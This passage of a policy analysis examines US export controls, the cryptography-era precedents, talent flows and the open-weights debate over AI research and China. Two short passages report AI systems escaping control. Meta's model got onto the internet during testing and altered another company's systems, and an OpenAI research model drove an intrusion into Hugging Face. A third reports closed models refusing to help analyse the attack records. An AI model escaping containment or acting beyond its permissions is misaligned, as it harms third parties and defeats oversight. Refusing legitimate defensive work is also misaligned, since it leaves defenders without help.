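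Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what the 2018 act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week later Commerce withdrew the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to impose the controls.

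The threat of another such letter may matter more than the original. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the government's "voluntary" review of new models before release as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A company facing that threat may delay a release even if it would win in court.

### What the cryptography fights settled

The government has tried before to control civilian research it thought would help its enemies. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a National Security Agency (NSA) employee, wrote to the main American society of electrical engineers. He warned that publishing or presenting cryptography research without a licence might break arms-export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work himself, because the university's lawyers thought a professor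 would be easier to defend. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring licences for private cryptography research was unconstitutional.

The NSA then sought cooperation. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a university association, recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publishing. One member, George Davida, dissented. The government had earlier imposed a secrecy order on his patent application, then lifted it. Some researchers submitted papers. The agency asked for few changes, which authors were free to refuse, and public research on cryptography still flourished.

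Three lawsuits in the 1990s tested the controls on encryption code. In one, Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department let the book go but required a licence for the disk. A federal district court in Washington upheld that decision in 1996. It assumed that the code was speech but held that the government was regulating it because of what it could do on a computer, not because of the ideas it expressed. An appeals court later sent the case back without deciding the issue, because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls. The department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still exempt printed encryption source code but may restrict electronic copies.

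Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The government eventually dropped its claim over the paper but kept fighting over the code. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The court objected that the rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and allowed no judicial review. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding precedent.

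Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his class on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The opinion still stands, unlike the one in Bernstein. But the judges also said that courts must weigh what code does, and they sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

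The same reasoning easily applies to AI papers. A paper explains ideas to human readers, and even in the 1990s the government gave up trying to require a license for Bernstein's. A licensing scheme for AI papers under today's export law would also have some of the flaws the Ninth Circuit panel found, since the 2018 act still shields most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review. The government could win an exceptional case. In 1979 a judge relied on a statute specific to nuclear secrets to temporarily bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A paper on more efficient training is much less directly related to a weapon than that article was.

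Weights are harder to defend as speech, because nobody reads billions of numbers for their ideas and a computer can run them directly. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat weights the same way. Developers would answer that researchers study, modify and discuss weights, much as Junger's students might have studied his code. Legion also argues in its lawsuit that Fable and its outputs are informational material, a category that American sanctions law protects but the EAR do not. A narrow control on weights shown to be dangerous would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge, but a ban on all open weights would have a much smaller chance.

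Researchers can also withhold their own work. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that the companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics protecting the internet. The companies had told the government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Their stated reason was internet security, not China, and the secrecy should matter less once people replace the vulnerable systems. Replacing systems would not remove the reason for withholding a general training method from China, so the method would have to stay secret indefinitely.

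### Secrecy and conditions on federal money

Classification is the oldest way to keep research secret, but it applies to few AI labs. Under the president's classification order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot classify basic research unless it is clearly related to national security. A method that OpenAI develops with its own money falls outside the order. The government can impose secrecy on a private patent application, as it did on Davida's, but a lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent.

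Agencies have more influence over research they pay for, because they can make secrecy or review a condition of the contract. The researchers then lose the protection of section 734.8 until they meet that condition. The Constitution still limits such conditions. In 1991 a federal court ruled for Stanford, which had lost a contract for artificial-heart research after refusing to seek government approval before publishing preliminary findings.

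Government policy has also limited restrictions on publication since 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted", and that the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if national security requires controlling it. The government may not restrict unclassified research of this kind or its publication, except as statutes provide. The directive followed a 1982 National Academies study, which found that open university research accounted for very little of the technology lost to the Soviet Union.

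Universities defend the directive because it draws a clear line. Research is either classified and done in secure facilities by cleared staff, or open to any student and any reader. Universities fear a vague middle category in which nobody knows what they may publish and a foreign student might have to leave a project halfway through. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, also backed the directive in a 2019 study for the National Science Foundation and recommended treating hidden foreign ties as a breach of research integrity.

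China can exploit published AI research much better than the Soviet Union could exploit American computing research, so the 1982 finding may not hold today, though the case for a clear line does not depend on it. The directive is only presidential policy, so any president can revoke it, and it does not cover research that companies fund themselves. Revoking it would therefore give the government more freedom to attach conditions to university grants, but no new power over companies such as Google.

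Recent funding limits have restricted collaboration with Chinese institutions, not publication. In 2024 Republican staff of the House Select Committee on China counted almost 9,000 papers that had Chinese co-authors and funding from American defence or intelligence agencies. In 2026 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, limited the work that researchers they fund can do with Chinese institutions. An American professor may have to give up a co-author in Beijing to keep a grant, but can still post the paper publicly, where the former co-author can read it.

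## What restrictions would cost the United States, and what they would delay

Many of the researchers behind American AI grew up in China, so a rule that drove them away could harm the United States more than withholding the papers would help it. In one sample of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 27% had earned their first degree in China and 31% in the United States. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study that put the Chinese share at 38% in 2022.

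### Researchers from China

Most of the Chinese AI researchers who came to the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisits the 2019 sample of 675 researchers who wrote 175 randomly chosen papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked or studied at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

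With a sample of only 100 people, the true share leaving for China could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. That share also doesn't measure how much one person can matter. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023.

The follow-up could not include researchers who never came to the United States. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best researchers are now staying in China, though they call the data limited.

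DeepSeek's staff fit that pattern. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found affiliations for 201 of the people credited on the company's first five papers. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point been at an American one, mostly for a single year. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 271 people with known affiliations, of whom 145 had been only at Chinese institutions and 80 had American experience. Most of those 80 now work in China.

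The American figures may be too high. The career data come from OpenAlex, an online catalogue of publications that can mix up people who share a name. The 2025 data list some of DeepSeek's authors as currently working at places such as a Boston children's hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which seems unlikely for people building language models.

These findings support arguments both for and against publication controls. An engineer who never left China presumably learned about the transformer from papers, so open publication helped train DeepSeek's team. But that team now does original work and can teach the next one.

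The best evidence on how government pressure affects such researchers comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022. Its stated target was economic espionage, but it often pursued academics for not disclosing Chinese ties on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that it openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. One was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose laboratory closed after his arrest. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

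Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and departures increased by 75% after the programme began, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. The programme can't have caused all of that increase. Returns to China had been rising for years before 2018 as Chinese universities offered more money and better jobs, and the largest group of departing scientists worked in the life sciences, not computing.

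Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. They found that 61% had thought about leaving the country, and that 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. The respondents were not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm. There is also some evidence of harm among those who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after investigations by the National Institutes of Health, scientists who had worked with Chinese partners published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact.

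These studies measured the effects of investigations, visa trouble and travel bans, not publication controls, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen if the government delayed papers. Someone who fears prosecution over a grant form has a much stronger reason to leave than someone whose paper comes out six months late. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their methods secret and still attract excellent researchers, though they can pay far more than a university. A publication control would be most like the China Initiative if it threatened individuals with punishment, as Hawley's bill did with its fines and possible deportation.

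A control that did drive researchers out would partly defeat its own purpose. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that returning scientists take tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. Lee thinks the loss of future students may be the larger problem. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, likewise argues that the American talent system has gained a great deal from decades of Chinese students.

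### The argument for an American open ecosystem

In Washington, the case for openness has mainly concerned model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on whether the government should restrict these weights. The NTIA accepted that China could use American weights to improve its own AI. But it found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and it saw a risk that other countries would turn to rival models if American ones were unavailable. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

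The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models. The administration argued that they could become global standards in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value", and it wanted those standards to be American. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the plan also called for stronger enforcement of chip controls and wider controls on chipmaking equipment. Promoting open models while restricting chips makes sense if China is short of chips and the United States wants others to use its models.

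*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from technology companies dated 24 July 2026, argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, and that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". The letter had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft. It contains no figures and does not mention China.

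Other signatories besides Nvidia and Replit also stand to profit. AMD and Dell sell machines that run downloaded models, and Amazon and CoreWeave rent out such machines. Although the letter is about American leadership, its signatories also include France's Mistral and Lenovo, a computer maker founded in Beijing.

The letter opposed a ban on open weights, but a narrower proposal had alarmed the industry. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. That would stop an American start-up from building on Kimi or Qwen, but Chinese labs could still download every American open model. Limits on American releases would keep new American weights from both Chinese labs and the start-up, which would then have more reason to use Kimi. If the government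 imposed both restrictions, the start-up could use only the models that closed labs chose to sell it.

The administration has so far not restricted American open releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had excluded open models from its voluntary reviews of new AI systems. The unpublished framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. But Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies the same day that they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models.

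Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) points out that the exemption also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The reviews depend on companies that want the government's goodwill, and a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said, "China doesn't care about that." Including the Chinese models in the reviews would therefore probably have changed little.

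MacCarthy has a better objection, which is that models whose weights are released would escape review. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, so that version would not be reviewed. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had the same loophole.

### Would users switch to Chinese models?

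Supporters of openness predict that if American companies stop releasing weights, users will move to Chinese models, as many already have. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, estimated that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Stanford researchers found that 63% of the modified models posted there that September were based on Chinese originals. Dunivin's count of scientific papers is further evidence of this shift.

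Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test may download the same file a thousand times. The figures also leave out closed models. Some people who download a model can't run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. The number of derivative models is slightly better evidence because making one takes some work, but a hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a bank's main system.

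It is also unclear how much of the shift American withdrawal caused. Meta became more cautious about open release in 2025 and Llama lost ground to Qwen, but Alibaba was also releasing better models in many sizes. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, American start-ups that build on Kimi and Qwen often cite performance and cost. These start-ups would presumably use an American open model that was as good and as cheap.

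The harm from losing these users is easy to exaggerate, because someone who runs a downloaded Chinese model on their own computers normally sends its maker neither money nor data. China gains less directly, for example from developers who know its tools, foreign governments that build on its models, and some influence over those models' output about Chinese politics.

Chinese labs have their own reasons for releasing their models' weights. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the advantage of a closed model is temporary, and that open release earns respect and attracts talent. American companies used to publish papers for much the same reason. Open weights also appeal to foreign customers who would not trust a service hosted in China with their data.

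Chinese officials also saw a diplomatic use. According to Commey, China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities and for helping developing countries build up their AI.

However, China drafted new export controls in October 2026, so its commitment to openness looks less permanent. If Beijing used them to hold back its labs' best models, foreign users could keep the versions they had already downloaded but might not get the next ones. If the United States then became less open too, it would lose fewer users to China. Restricting the models would also suggest that Chinese officials share the American worry about giving too much away, now that their labs have more to lose.

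### What a delay is worth

Advocates of withholding can argue that even a short delay is useful. Chinese labs are only months behind, but a few months matter more when research is moving faster. If the pace doubles, a three-month delay holds a rival back by as much progress as a six-month delay did before. A small lead could grow if AI systems increasingly help to design their successors. In cybersecurity, a few weeks might give defenders enough time to fix the flaws a new model can find, before attackers have a similar model. Withholding is also easier to reverse than publishing, because a lab can publish later but cannot take back weights it has released. Analysts at CNAS and CSIS, two Washington security think tanks, see security risks in some releases.

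Whether a delay helps depends on who has to wait. Commey built a mathematical model of this for a lab that has a system useful for both attack and defence. If the lab keeps the weights, other people can still get a substitute by developing one, stealing one, distilling one or waiting for a competitor to publish. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ, per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having nothing after t years is e^(−λt). Open release would give everyone the system immediately, so the capability it adds for a group at time t is:

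added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the system is to that group. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 17 months. Suppose the system is equally useful to both, so that q is 1. After one year:

adversaries: e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39

defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50

By then 61% of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, compared with only half of the defenders, so withholding has hurt the defenders more. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release helps 82% of the adversaries and only 22% of the defenders.

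Withholding a model delays Chinese labs less than most other groups, because they have money, skilled engineers and several ways of getting a substitute. It delays amateurs much more, because they could never build or steal one. Delaying amateurs is a good reason to keep a really dangerous model closed, but it has little to do with China.

Commey also considers giving selected defenders the system first. If they put protection in place at rate μ and the public release comes after τ years, the chance that they finish before both the adversaries and the release is:

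μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose adversaries need three months on average (λ = 4) and the head start is one year. Defenders who need two years on average (μ = 0.5) finish in time 11% of the time, while those who need one month (μ = 12) do so 75% of the time. Even a short lead can therefore be valuable if someone is ready to use it.

These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, including the harm from amateurs and the permanence of release. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of combinations and permanent control in 18%, but permanent control's share rose to 32% when the assumptions ranged more widely. The calculation is also about releasing finished models, not publishing papers.

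Withholding can hurt defenders, as a break-in at Hugging Face showed in July 2026. An AI agent got into the company's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the closed models they tried through commercial services refused because the material looked like hacking. They finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. This is only one case, and the commercial services could create exceptions for emergencies.

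### Narrower measures

Some of the researchers who have studied China's technology gathering most closely want the United States to read more foreign research rather than publish less of its own. In 2020, CSET researchers proposed that the government set up a national centre to analyse foreign science from open sources, in addition to the monitoring and immigration that Hannas and Chang recommended. DeepSeek's papers suggest that the centre would have plenty of material. Sheehan and Zhuang also recommend research grants and more certainty about visas. These measures would not slow China down, but they would help the United States without reducing what American researchers can publish.

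Commey recommends a review before each release of model weights. The reviewer would name the groups affected, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, and describe what protections defenders could put in place and by when. A lab could then release an ordinary model immediately, but delay one with dangerous hacking skills while defenders fixed the flaws that model had found.

MacCarthy wants mandatory testing for all powerful models, open and closed, Chinese and American, and a ban on any that fail. Critics reply that nobody can recall weights once they are online. MacCarthy answers that the government could still order Hugging Face and the big cloud companies to stop offering them. That would make a dangerous model harder for ordinary users to get, but a Chinese lab could keep a copy it had already downloaded.

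The two camps are fairly close on only one kind of leak, distillation. The signatories of the July letter defend the technique but accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying from closed models. Anthropic also wants action against such copying.
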